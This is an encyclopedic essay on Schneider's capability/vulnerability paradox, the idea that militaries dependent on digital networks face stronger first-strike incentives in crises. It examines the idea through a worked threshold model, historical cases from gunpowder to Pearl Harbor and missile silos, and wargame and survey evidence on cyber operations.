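# Schneider's capability/vulnerability paradox: digital military power and the incentive to strike first

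## The argument: why digital dependence could reward a first strike

The capability/vulnerability paradox, proposed by the American political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider in 2016, is the claim that the digital technology that makes a military dominant can also help start a war neither side wanted. Armed forces that share data over networks see further and hit more accurately than forces that do not. But if they can no longer fight without those networks, the networks become the target an enemy most wants to destroy at the start of a war. Their owner then has a reason to attack before that happens.

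Schneider came to the subject after six years as an Air Force officer in South Korea and Japan. As a doctoral student, she set out the argument in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The argument then became the first of three articles in her George Washington University dissertation, *The Information Revolution and International Stability* (2018), and in 2019 the *Journal of Strategic Studies* published "The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions". By then Schneider was treating computing as the latest of several military revolutions, the term in this literature for changes in technology or society that transform how states produce military power.

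### Crisis stability and reciprocal fear

Schneider's paradox concerns only crisis stability, which exists when neither side in a tense confrontation gains by attacking first. In *Article Review 137*, a review of the journal issue that carried Schneider's article, Grauer (2020) distinguishes crisis stability from the absence of reasons to race for arms in peacetime and the absence of reasons to escalate once a war has begun. Strategists often call all three "strategic stability", but they have never agreed on what that term means, according to the historical essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*.

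Cold War strategists thought some vulnerability was good. If each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker, neither had a reason to attack first. This works when countries are vulnerable but their weapons are safe. Schneider worries about weapons that are themselves vulnerable, because they are of little use without data that an enemy could attack.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling examined whether fear alone could lead two sides into war, with a small chance of attack growing as each side comes to fear the other's fear. The version printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) gives the example of a householder who meets a burglar downstairs. Each may shoot because the other may, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing. Between governments, Schelling writes, this reasoning ends with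 "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must."

### From better networks to a reason to attack

Schneider's argument starts from the premise that digital technology makes militaries more capable. Headquarters staff who once waited for radio reports now watch live video, and missiles receive new targeting data by satellite. Schneider sorts states into three levels by how much they rely on such technology.

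A digitally independent state uses almost no digital technology in conventional war. Its weapons mostly work alone and within line of sight, and its commanders talk by cable, radio or analogue satellite relay. Such a state has trouble coordinating scattered forces, but it has little worth hacking. Schneider's examples are Cuba and Zimbabwe, and she thinks a lack of money or outside threats usually explains digital independence better than strategy does. A digitally enabled state fights better with networks but can still fight without them. For example, a radar crew may take target data from elsewhere but can fall back on its own radar. Most countries are in this group, including Japan, South Korea, Iran and Brazil. A digitally dependent state has no workable fallback. It has moved intelligence, targeting and navigation from ships and aircraft into central databases, and its weapons need a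 digital feed to be effective. In 2016 Schneider thought that few states, if any, were fully dependent, though the United States, Britain and increasingly China were moving in that direction.

Militaries give up the fallback mostly because keeping it takes money and time every year, and it helps only when the digital systems fail. Schneider's short restatement in The National Interest, *America's Digital Dependency and the Capability/Vulnerability Paradox*, mentions the price of weapons that can work with or without digital systems and the training hours that commanders would have to take from practice with the digital system. Saving that money and time turns a digitally enabled force into a dependent one without anyone having to decide on it.

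The stronger state's dependence on digital networks gives both sides in a crisis an incentive to strike first. The weaker state knows that it cannot survive a war against an opponent whose networks are running, so its best chance is to cripple them before the fighting starts. The stronger state knows this, and also knows that it cannot operate effectively without its networks. Even though it would easily win a long war, it may therefore feel obliged to start the fighting, using its conventional superiority early against whatever the weaker state would use to attack those networks.

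The stronger state's half of the argument has a gap, because bombers can destroy missiles and jamming stations but can do little about malicious code that an enemy planted in a network months earlier. A strike may even prompt the enemy to activate that code. Pre-emption makes most sense where the threat to the networks is physical, or where the hackers depend on facilities that the stronger state can find.

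Schneider summarises the 2016 theory in a table that pairs capability with vulnerability:

| | High vulnerability | Low vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | Dependent states: the strongest, and the likeliest to slide into a war nobody planned | "Not possible", given the technology of 2016 |
| Medium capability | Enabled states with exposed networks | Enabled states with well-protected networks: the best outcome, rated "most stable" |
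| Low capability | States that Schneider labels "digitally incompetent" | Independent states: the likeliest to lose a war, and the least likely to stumble into one |

Schneider's labels are not entirely consistent. She marks one cell "most stable" but a different one as least likely to produce an inadvertent conflict, presumably because she thinks the best case has to include a fair chance of winning. The top-right cell matters most because the paradox would disappear if a state could build a force that was highly capable and hard to cripple. Schneider ruled this out in 2016, arguing that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace.

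Schneider also argues that networks differ from earlier weapons. An enemy who exploits a weakness in a rifle or a tank defeats only that rifle or tank. Networks are more like roads, railways or the combustion engine, which many weapons depend on at once. (The engine made armed forces dependent on oil, and Schneider counts Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor among the results.) One successful attack on shared infrastructure can therefore spoil a whole operation. Schneider calls the resulting capabilities and vulnerabilities "exponential", which is best taken as a figure of speech, since she offers no measurement. But she is right that units that look separate can fail together if they draw on the same data.

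By 2019 the claim had become more conditional. Instability now required both that a force depend heavily on the new capability and that an adversary be able to exploit the resulting weakness. An adversary gains nothing from targeting a dependent force's networks if it cannot reach them, and a force that uses vulnerable networks without depending on them loses only part of its strength when they fail. The danger therefore depends largely on how a state builds its systems. In Grauer's account of the article, crises are particularly unstable when one or both sides rely on centralised information systems that are open to attack, and more likely to be stable when both use diffuse networks that can survive a targeted blow. Centralisation matters because strikes on a few data centres could disable hundreds of units that the attacker could never have fought one by one.

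This revises Schneider's earlier theory. In 2016 Schneider listed "less diffuse networks" among the things that protect digitally independent states, since a small network has few points of entry. Spreading a network out adds points of entry but lowers the value of each. Whether that is worth doing depends on whether an intruder who gets in at one point can move to the others. If not, engineers might be able to build a network that fits the cell Schneider left empty in 2016.

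### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and not Schneider's own. Let peace be worth W to a state, striking first F, and being struck first S, where W is the largest and S the smallest. Let p be the chance, in its leaders' judgment, that the enemy will attack if they wait. Waiting is then worth pS + (1 − p)W on average, and striking is worth F. Striking pays when

p > (W − F) / (W − S).

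The numerator is what the state loses by attacking an enemy who would have held back, and the denominator is what it loses if the enemy strikes first. The last column of the table is for a refinement explained below.

| Force | W | F | S | Strikes if p exceeds | With simultaneous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally enabled | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 50% | 67% |
| Digitally dependent | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 20% | 33% |
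| Networked, with good back-ups | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 62.5% | 77% |

Dependence lowers the threshold by making a force's own first strike more valuable and a surprise attack against it more damaging. If only the enabled force's first strike improves, from 0.7 to 0.8, the threshold falls from 50% to 33%. If its first strike stays at 0.7 but a surprise attack becomes ruinous, the threshold falls to 30%. The dependent force has both changes, and its threshold is 20%. The force with good back-ups also gains more from striking first than the enabled force does, but its leaders can wait longer because a surprise attack would do it so little damage.

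So far the example assumes that a first strike works equally well whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Schelling instead gave simultaneous attack a separate value. He set peace at 1, a successful surprise at h, suffering one at −h, and simultaneous attack at 0, so a player holds back as long as the chance of being attacked stays below 1 − h. If simultaneous attack is worth M here, the threshold becomes (W − F) / [(W − F) + (M − S)]. With M halfway between F and S, as in the last column of the table, all the thresholds rise, but the dependent force still has the lowest. If striking does nothing to blunt an attack already on its way, as may be true of code planted in advance, then M equals S, the threshold reaches 100%, and fear by itself never justifies going first.

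Schelling's other result makes it hard to describe this as a spiral. He gave each of two calculating players a fixed, known chance of attacking for no good reason, and found that mutual fear never multiplied those chances. Fear either adds nothing or leads both players to attack. With his numbers (h = 0.5) and a 20% chance on each side, both hold back. With 80% on one side and 20% on the other, both attack, one in self-defence and the other because it expects that attack. In Schneider's case, one dependent force may therefore be enough to upset a crisis. If its leaders put the chance of attack at 25%, they strike, and an enabled rival who would have waited until 50% has every reason to strike first. But dependence does not produce the 25% estimate, which must come from something else.

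Schelling found two ways that each side's fear of attack could increase the other's. The first is nervousness, where a frightened side is more likely to shoot, which frightens the other. The second is faulty warning. Operators determined not to miss an attacking plane will sometimes mistake a seagull for one, and the more they fear attack, the more of these errors they accept. The enemy sees the greater risk of a mistaken launch and adjusts its own warning system to accept more false alarms too.

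Networks could make the second problem worse because they also fail by accident. On 8 July 2015, a router fault grounded 1,200 United Airlines flights, and a software problem stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for four hours. Schneider cites that day to show that digital dependence reaches well beyond the armed forces. If a dependent force suffered such a fault during a crisis, it might easily mistake it for the start of an attack.

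### Does cyberspace favour the attacker?

The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the technology of the time. In 2016 Schneider accepted what she called the current consensus that offence has the advantage in cyberspace. On this view, every new digital weapon adds something to defend without adding the same amount of defence. She allowed that later technology might change this. In the second article of her dissertation, she argued that the advantage was partly the result of human choices, because offensively minded writers of US doctrine had chosen technologies that led to further offence dominance.

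Others doubt that there is a single balance between attack and defence. Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, argued in *International Security* in 2017 that the costs of each depend mainly on how skilfully particular organisations manage complex technology. She estimated that Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. If she is right, Schneider's "not possible" is too strong, since a military that was well run everywhere that mattered could be dependent on digital technology and only moderately exposed.

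Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used formal modelling to reach a different objection in an article published alongside Schneider's in 2019. As Grauer summarises their result, a build-up of cyber capabilities helps attackers at first and defenders later. On this account, a general offensive advantage would be temporary. A state could still face a crisis while attackers have the advantage, and Grauer's summary does not indicate how long that period lasts. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the pattern does not hold for every weapon, since a race to acquire precision-guided missiles mainly benefits attackers. This finding supports Schneider's argument, because Schneider's 2016 report covers physical as well as virtual attacks on networks, and a data centre with perfect software can still be located and struck.

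In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke raises the possibility that an offensive advantage in cyberspace makes conventional war less attractive. Attacking forces generally need command and communications more than defending forces do, so invasions become harder to run if networks are easy to break. But he adds that disabling a network may take time, which rewards whoever starts early, and that striking first may weaken the other side's ability to retaliate. He thinks this first-mover advantage might outweigh the pacifying effect. Schneider's argument needs such an advantage, because crisis stability depends on how much a side gains by going first, and an attacker can have a general advantage without gaining anything from going first.

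### Would the weaker side gain anything?

Gartzke mainly questions the weaker state's motive for attacking. He was writing about cyberwar in general, three years before Schneider's report, and later helped organise the conference that led to her project. He argues that people who worry about cyberattack list what an enemy could do but seldom ask what the enemy would gain. Most of the damage is temporary. Once engineers restore the power and telephones, the balance of forces is the same as before, except that the victim is angry and has found the hole in its defences. Gartzke calls such an attack a "soft kill", useful only if the attacker follows it with physical force while the target is still disabled. He compares it to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared trenches that infantry still had to take. Following up takes strong conventional forces, so he expects cyberattack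 to suit strong states attacking weak ones.

This seems right for a weak state with no army to send, because blinding a superpower for two days achieves nothing if the attacker cannot use the time. The weaker state in Schneider's argument therefore has to be strong enough to take advantage of the disruption. Her 2016 wording, which extends to adversaries who could not compete in a full digital war, is too broad.

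She has replies, though. Gartzke's standard case is a foreign power trying to subdue the United States, but a state that wants only an island or a border province needs much less disruption, and a short interruption might give it enough time to take the territory. Gartzke also accepts that using cyberattacks against forces in the field is "a valid and possibly important concern". And while the damage from a cyberattack is temporary, if a weaker state hits a satellite ground station with a missile, the harm will outlast the crisis.

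Gartzke's own account of cyber threats offers a further reply. He argues that they are poor tools for coercion because a state has to reveal how it can break into a network to prove that it can, and the target then closes the gap. He also observes that, more generally, when a threat would spoil an attack, a state may be tempted to strike without threatening. In a crisis, that temptation encourages early use, because the weaker state also cannot be sure that its best weapon will still work next month.

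The objection also weakens the stronger state's incentive to strike first. Under Gartzke's reasoning, that state could still exploit a first strike, but in Schneider's argument it attacks out of fear, and it should be less afraid of a rival that cannot follow up its own strike. In the worked example, the stronger state's threshold stays at 20% while its estimate of p falls. The two states' incentives reinforce each other most where the weaker side has capable forces close to something it wants and the stronger side's networks run through a few places those forces can reach.

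## Historical evidence: gunpowder, mass armies, oil and the Cold War

If Schneider is right, crises should have been dangerous long before computers, whenever a force relied heavily on a new source of strength that an enemy could take away. In 2019 she looked for this pattern in earlier military revolutions, using histories of gunpowder supply in the American Revolution, conscription in revolutionary and Napoleonic France, and oil. These cases support her argument to very different degrees.

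### Gunpowder

An army with muskets and cannon can do little without powder, and in 1775 the American colonists made almost none. The historian Orlando Stephenson, whose 1925 article Schneider cites, estimated that over nine-tenths of their powder in the first two and a half years of the war came from abroad, either ready-made or as saltpetre, its main ingredient. In August 1775 George Washington discovered that the army besieging Boston had about nine rounds per man.

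In October 1774 the British government banned exports of arms and powder to the colonies. The powder already there sat in a few public magazines, so a handful of raids could disarm a province. General Thomas Gage had already emptied one magazine near Boston in September. In December, colonists in New Hampshire heard that troops were coming to secure the powder in a fort at Portsmouth, so they stormed the fort and carried off about 100 barrels. The war began the following April, when Gage sent soldiers to destroy the stores at Concord.

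This is close to what Schneider describes, since powder was stored centrally and each side hurried to reach it first. But only the colonists were exposed. Britain had its own mills and Indian saltpetre, so Gage was attacking their supply without much fear for his own. The race for powder also explains when and where the shooting started better than it explains the rebellion, which had political causes.

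### Mass armies and the railways of 1914

In August 1793 the French government declared the *levée en masse*, which committed the whole population to the war effort and conscripted young unmarried men. The Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* describes the French Revolution as the start of a military revolution with which Napoleon threatened the entire European state system. His armies depended on a population willing to serve and pay. An enemy could try to turn that population against its government. Britain tried this in 1795 by landing French royalists in Brittany, but the landing failed. No quick attack could have removed the source of French strength, so France's dependence on its population gave an enemy little reason to strike first.

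France was nonetheless at war for most of the period from 1792 to 1815. In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 essay for The National Interest, Andrew Krepinevich argues that military revolutions let smaller powers challenge greater ones by using new ideas and organisation in place of resources. His examples include Napoleonic France and, in naval aviation, Japan between the world wars. A state with this kind of lead has a motive to use it before its rivals catch up, which suggests another reason why military revolutions and wars go together. That motive would exist even if the new force had no weakness, so a war following a military revolution is not in itself evidence for Schneider's paradox.

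Mass armies acquired an exploitable weakness once they relied on railways. By 1914 the continental powers kept most of their soldiers at home as reservists and needed trains to assemble them. An army that finished first could attack one that was still gathering. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russians were ready, and the plan required German troops to seize the Belgian railway junction of Liège within days. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German generals saw every day of waiting as a loss. The plan had no workable fallback. When the Kaiser asked on 1 August to send the whole army east instead, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of staff, replied that such a move could not be improvised.

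The railways of 1914 are an established analogy for cyber conflict, and the Carnegie Endowment's volume on such analogies includes a chapter about them by the historian Francis Gavin. In both cases, a technology that makes forces stronger also rewards speed. But in 1914 the advantage came from using one's own railways first, not from wrecking the enemy's. Mobilisation was also impossible to hide, so each government's preparations alarmed the others within days. Preparations for a cyberattack are usually secret, which makes surprise easier but gives the other side less cause for alarm unless it finds the code.

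Historians also disagree about how much the railways mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed mobilisation timetables for the First World War, while Fritz Fischer blamed German ambitions. Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera, political scientists Schneider cites, emphasised a "cult of the offensive" among the generals, who expected attack to win quickly even though trenches and machine guns favoured defence. If they are right, leaders can feel a strong incentive to strike first that the technology does not justify. The same could happen with digital networks if leaders overestimate what hackers can do.

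### Oil and Pearl Harbor

Oil was the main historical example in Schneider's 2016 report. Combustion engines made tanks, aircraft and ships far more effective. But she argues that states that relied on these engines and had no oil of their own were drawn towards attacking first to protect their supply.

Japan had one of the world's strongest navies and bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's American assets. The freeze became an oil embargo in practice, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile joined it. The Japanese navy had perhaps two years of fuel, and less if it fought. Japan's leaders could accept American terms, which came to include withdrawing from China, or take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies by force. They chose force and attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December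 mainly to stop the US Pacific Fleet from interfering.

Schneider writes that the embargo "played heavily" in the decision, and this seems right. A comparison with the United States also supports the conditional version of her claim. American forces needed fuel as much as Japan's did, but only Japan's dependence was exploitable, because the United States produced more than half of the world's oil and no enemy could cut off its supply.

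Still, the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion. Japan had been at full-scale war in China since 1937, and its leaders could probably have regained their oil supply by withdrawing. The naval balance was also about to turn against Japan, because Congress had authorised a 70% increase in the size of the US Navy in 1940. Germany's victories that year had left French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended. Japan might have gone to war even with plenty of oil, and the embargo mostly explains why it did so in 1941.

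An embargo also works more slowly than a disabling strike. A successful attack on a network takes effect at once, so the network's owner has to worry about an imminent attack. Japan's fuel ran down over months, which gave it a reason to strike even if it expected no American attack. In the notation of the worked example, the value of peace, W, was falling. Once W drops below F, the value of striking first, a state gains by striking even if p, the chance of being attacked, is zero.

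Schneider calls Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor pre-emptive, but political scientists usually reserve that word for a strike against an enemy whose own attack seems imminent. They call a war preventive when a state starts it to escape a worsening position. Pearl Harbor is good evidence that dependence on oil can push a state into war, but much weaker evidence for the mutual fear that Schneider's crisis argument relies on.

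At Pearl Harbor, Japanese pilots bombed ships and airfields but left the Pacific Fleet's fuel, about 4.5 million barrels of oil in exposed tanks. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took command of the fleet that month, later thought that losing the oil would have prolonged the war by two years. Japan had gone to war over its own need for fuel, yet its planners gave little priority to the enemy's supply. A military's dependence on a vulnerable resource therefore does not guarantee that an enemy will attack that resource.

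### Missiles in silos

Schneider used the Cold War only briefly in 2016, mentioning a government audit that found the US nuclear command system still using floppy disks and noting that its age made it harder to hack. The larger comparison comes from the scholars she cites in 2019. Robert Jervis analysed how one state's efforts to make itself safe can make another less safe. Barry Posen argued that conventional attacks might damage an enemy's nuclear forces, and so provoke escalation, without anyone intending it. Stephen Cimbala wrote a book on first-strike stability. In *Nuclear Crisis Management and Deterrence*, Cimbala (2018) applied the same concerns to cyberwar, which he thinks could strain nuclear deterrence, perhaps fatally, if it came before or during a crisis.

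The standard illustration of this tradition involves missiles that carry several warheads each. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target silo, and warheads fail independently. Two warheads both miss with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so an attack with two per silo destroys about 96 silos. The attack takes 200 warheads, and whether it makes sense depends on how many missiles are needed to carry them.

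| Warheads per missile | Missiles needed | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, more than either side has | – | – |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | about 4 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 | about 4 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | about 4 |

With one warhead per missile, an attacker does best by firing all its missiles, one at each silo. This destroys about 80 missiles and leaves the victim with 20 and the attacker with none. If the attacker instead aims two warheads at each silo, it destroys 0.48 missiles per warhead, so it destroys more missiles than it uses once each of its missiles carries three or more warheads. With ten warheads per missile, the side that strikes first ends up with 80 missiles and the other side with four.

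Putting ten warheads on a missile creates the same paradox Schneider describes, because it makes the missile more powerful but also a better target, since two enemy warheads can destroy ten. A data centre that serves hundreds of units resembles a silo with many warheads, because much of the force depends on a few targets. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge accept in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* that ballistic and cruise missiles may have added to instability by shortening decision times and raising the possibility of a disarming first strike.

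However, both superpowers could also fall back on missiles carried by submarines, which an attack on silos could not reach, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. In Schneider's terms, their forces were closer to digitally enabled than to digitally dependent. The calculation for silos alone therefore exaggerates how tempting a first strike was.

The outcome of a cyberattack is also much harder to predict. On the assumptions above, a missile attack has less than a 1% chance of leaving ten or more silos intact. Suppose instead that an attacker has one piece of code that will disable all 100 of an enemy's units if a certain flaw is still there, and none if engineers have fixed it. If the chance of success is 96%, the average result is the same as for the missiles, but there is a 4% chance of facing the entire enemy force. The attacker would also have trouble knowing that the figure was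 96%, because testing the code on the real target could reveal the code. Missile planners had a milder version of this problem, since they could test single missiles but never a mass attack, in which a shared guidance error might spoil many shots at once. Engineers can also often restore a network after an attack, which they can't do with a destroyed silo.

It is unclear whether this uncertainty makes a crisis safer. It should discourage an attacker who needs to be sure of success, but it may also frighten a defender who cannot tell which systems will work. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, calls existing thinking about when cyber operations cause nuclear instability "rife with contradictory suppositions". For example, some expect entangled systems to restrain both sides, while others think they could lead to inadvertent nuclear war.

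Missile silos also differ from networks in how damage spreads, because losing one silo does not affect the others. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), a Texas National Security Review podcast episode, Schneider uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how a network breaks up as it loses parts. If 100 units communicate only through one hub, a random failure of one of the 101 parts has about a 1% chance of cutting everyone off, but an attacker who can find and reach the hub can do so with one hit. A network with many alternative routes avoids this extreme weakness but is somewhat less efficient.

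Connections can spread mistakes as well as damage. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to a roundtable of the same name, recounts an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert passed to other bases in the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

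### Did technology drive escalation?

Caitlin Talmadge's *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), published in the same journal issue as Schneider's article, tests the role of technology in three Cold War cases. According to Grauer, the cases involved new nuclear weapons, precision targeting and the targeting of command systems. Talmadge found little evidence that new technology was the main cause of escalation that states would otherwise have avoided. Technology was sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient, and it mostly strengthened pressures with political or military origins.

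One case is MC 48, the strategy NATO adopted in 1954. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns* recounts that the strategy relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation when the technology for carrying it out was still rudimentary. Policymakers became more cautious when the technology improved. If technology had been driving the threats, the threats should have grown with it.

Talmadge studies escalation within a war, while Schneider studies how wars begin, so Talmadge's finding does not refute Schneider's argument. A state may also be more willing to attack first in a crisis than to use nuclear weapons once fighting has begun. But the finding suggests that the fear of attack, which the worked example left unexplained, would come mostly from politics.

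The Cold War may also be a poor guide to other rivalries. South Asian Voices agrees with Talmadge that politics led India and Pakistan to escalate in 1999 and 2019, but argues that technology could matter more between them than it did between the superpowers. India and Pakistan are neighbours with unequal forces and frequent border clashes, so even a small improvement on one side might make the other fear a first strike.

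### What a few cases can establish

Schneider's historical cases make the mechanism plausible. Armies have come to depend on things that an enemy could take away, and at Concord and in Tokyo this dependence influenced when fighting began. The cases cannot establish how often this happens, because Pearl Harbor is easier to remember than the dependent forces that stayed at peace. For example, from the mid-1970s until 1991 both superpowers kept multiple-warhead missiles in silos, and neither attacked. The incentive could have been weak, or it could have been strong but outweighed by the fear of retaliation. To find out which, researchers would need a list of crises in which at least one side had an exposed dependence, including all the crises that ended quietly.

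## Evidence from wargames and surveys

A wargame is a simulated crisis in which players make the decisions and researchers record them. Organisers can change a force's weaknesses while keeping the rest of the crisis the same, which almost never happens in history. In the games that Schneider has run or analysed, players readily attacked weaknesses in the enemy's networks but seldom struck early out of fear for their own, which supports one half of her paradox more than the other.

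### Six years of American games

The third article in Schneider's dissertation uses six years of crisis wargames to study how American decision-makers think about cyber operations and escalation. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* describes what appear to be the same games, which the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In each game, 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders could use any instrument of American power to resolve the crisis. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players changed from game to game.

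In five of the six games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put forces on nuclear alert than to attack a network, and often explained that cyberattacks could "lead to nuclear war". The adversary carried out large cyberattacks in every game, and the organisers told players who was responsible, but no American team retaliated. One player said, "This is cyber—it's different psychologically."

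In the sixth game, the American team's leader opened with cyberattacks on domestic and military targets and followed them with a large conventional offensive. Gartzke expects this sequence from a strong state. Schneider attributes it to the leader's unusual willingness to take risks.

These players represented the stronger and more dependent state, which Schneider's theory predicts will attack early to protect its networks. Their patience is moderate evidence against the theory. The theory predicts that the stronger state will pre-empt with bombs and missiles, so reluctance to use cyberattacks is only partly relevant. The games also did not compare a force that could fight without its networks with one that could not.

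Schneider suggests that the United States may hold back because it can win by other means, or because its military long treated cyber weapons as similar to nuclear ones. She also suggests that virtual attacks may not provoke the gut reaction that physical ones do. If the first reason is the main one, the games provide little evidence about a weaker state, which cannot count on winning later.

### A weapon against the enemy's nuclear command system

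*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a later experiment that tested each half of the paradox separately. The researchers ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including Harvard, Sandia National Laboratories and a naval alumni event in Norway. About 71% of the players were American. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

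In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up a revolt in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some were warned that the enemy had such a weapon. Others were given both the weapon and the warning, or neither.

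| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own weakness | 38% | about 22% | 92% | 11% |
| Own weakness only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second scenario, every team that used them had the cyber weapon. The groups averaged fewer than 30 teams, so the percentages amount to about six teams in the first row and three in the second row. The difference between six and three could easily be luck. But if the cyber weapon made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 500 chance that all nine teams came from the half that had it.

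The result supports the half of the paradox in which a state attacks because the enemy has a weakness it can exploit. The cyber weapon also encouraged attacks by other means. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces, and all but four of them included a cyberattack on the command system. Some teams intended to follow the cyberattack with air strikes while the enemy could not launch.

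The other half of the paradox, that a state strikes early because of its own vulnerability, found much less support. No team's plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about its own command system. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One player reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

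That answer exposes a gap in the theory. In the notation of the worked example, a weakness lowers S, the value of being struck first, and so makes striking first more tempting. But players who suspected that their weapons might already be useless also had a lower F, the value of striking first. If F for the dependent force fell from 0.8 to 0.5, its threshold would rise from 20% to 50%, the same as the enabled force's. A state that suspects an intruder is already inside its networks has less reason to strike early, because fear for the networks favours an early strike only if they still work now and may not work later.

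Fear affected how some teams used the cyber weapon. One team with both the weapon and the weakness attacked the enemy's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system to buy time, writing, "We must assume our NC3 system is compromised." But in the first scenario, teams with both used the weapon about half as often as teams with the weapon alone, which suggests that fear of retaliation held them back. In the second scenario they used it slightly more often, a difference of only about three teams.

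Teams also responded to their weakness in ways that could start a war by accident. Some planned to automate nuclear launches or let lower-level commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under such an order, commanders could launch nuclear weapons after mistaking a network fault for an attack.

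Players trusted the cyber weapon more than they had reason to. The researchers described the weapon and the weakness in almost identical words, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to assume that the weapon would work and that they could repair the weakness. In the second scenario, just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included one in their plans. This overconfidence resembles the generals' "cult of the offensive" before 1914.

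The researchers deliberately made the weapon extreme, and note that such a capability is unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised command system with few back-ups. Their result therefore applies to the conditions under which the 2019 version of Schneider's claim predicts trouble. In her 2026 article on nuclear stability, Schneider argues that large hubs encourage deliberate escalation by making attackers confident of lasting effects, while many alternative routes make them less sure. The game fits this argument, since confidence drove the riskiest plans, but it did not vary the shape of the network.

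Even so, cyber operations did not make these crises much more violent overall. In *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, which uses the same series of games, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022) found that players mostly used cyber operations to support diplomacy before war began and to support military operations once war had escalated.

### Who retaliates against a cyberattack?

Surveys have found that the public is similarly reluctant to retaliate. In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Schneider compared Americans' reactions to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with the same effects, such as the destruction of a power plant. Respondents considered the cyberattack less serious and were less willing to respond with force. Kreps and Schneider concluded that people see a "firebreak", or sharp line, between cyber conflict and physical war. The Monkey Cage (2018)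 described a separate survey of 800 people in which about 52% chose to de-escalate a crisis, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to escalate with offensive action.

Restraint after an attack makes escalation less likely, but it may also make attacking first more attractive. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, draw this conclusion from the Kreps and Schneider survey. They ask why an adversary would not try a surprise cyberattack if Americans will not take it very seriously. The survey measured what people would do after an attack, so it cannot show whether the firebreak prevents wars or encourages a first strike.

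Threats might reduce the incentive to strike first. Booth and Reddie's *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026) reports on Tantalus, a game in which players choose an action, receive threats from other players and may then change their choice. Across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones. But players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, apparently because they considered such attacks inevitable. If a digitally dependent state did the same, its rival would have a stronger incentive to strike first than if the state had made threats.

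### Calm times and acute crises

Healey and Jervis offer a way to reconcile this restraint with Schneider's theory. They argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on how close the two sides are to war. In calm times, a cyberattack relieves pressure by giving leaders a way to act without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people but allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computers. Iran did not respond violently.

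Healey and Jervis expect the effect to reverse in an acute crisis. They call this the "escalation inversion". Cyber weapons work best as a surprise and may not work for long, so each side has a reason to use them early if war seems likely anyway. Healey and Jervis also think cyber conflict could itself cause a crisis, and that frequent crises would tempt states into bolder attacks.

There is fairly good evidence that cyber operations rarely escalate outside a crisis. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) counted 272 known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89 drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing websites. However, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses caution that such data provide no evidence about cyberattacks during a crisis, because rivals spend most of their time outside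 one.

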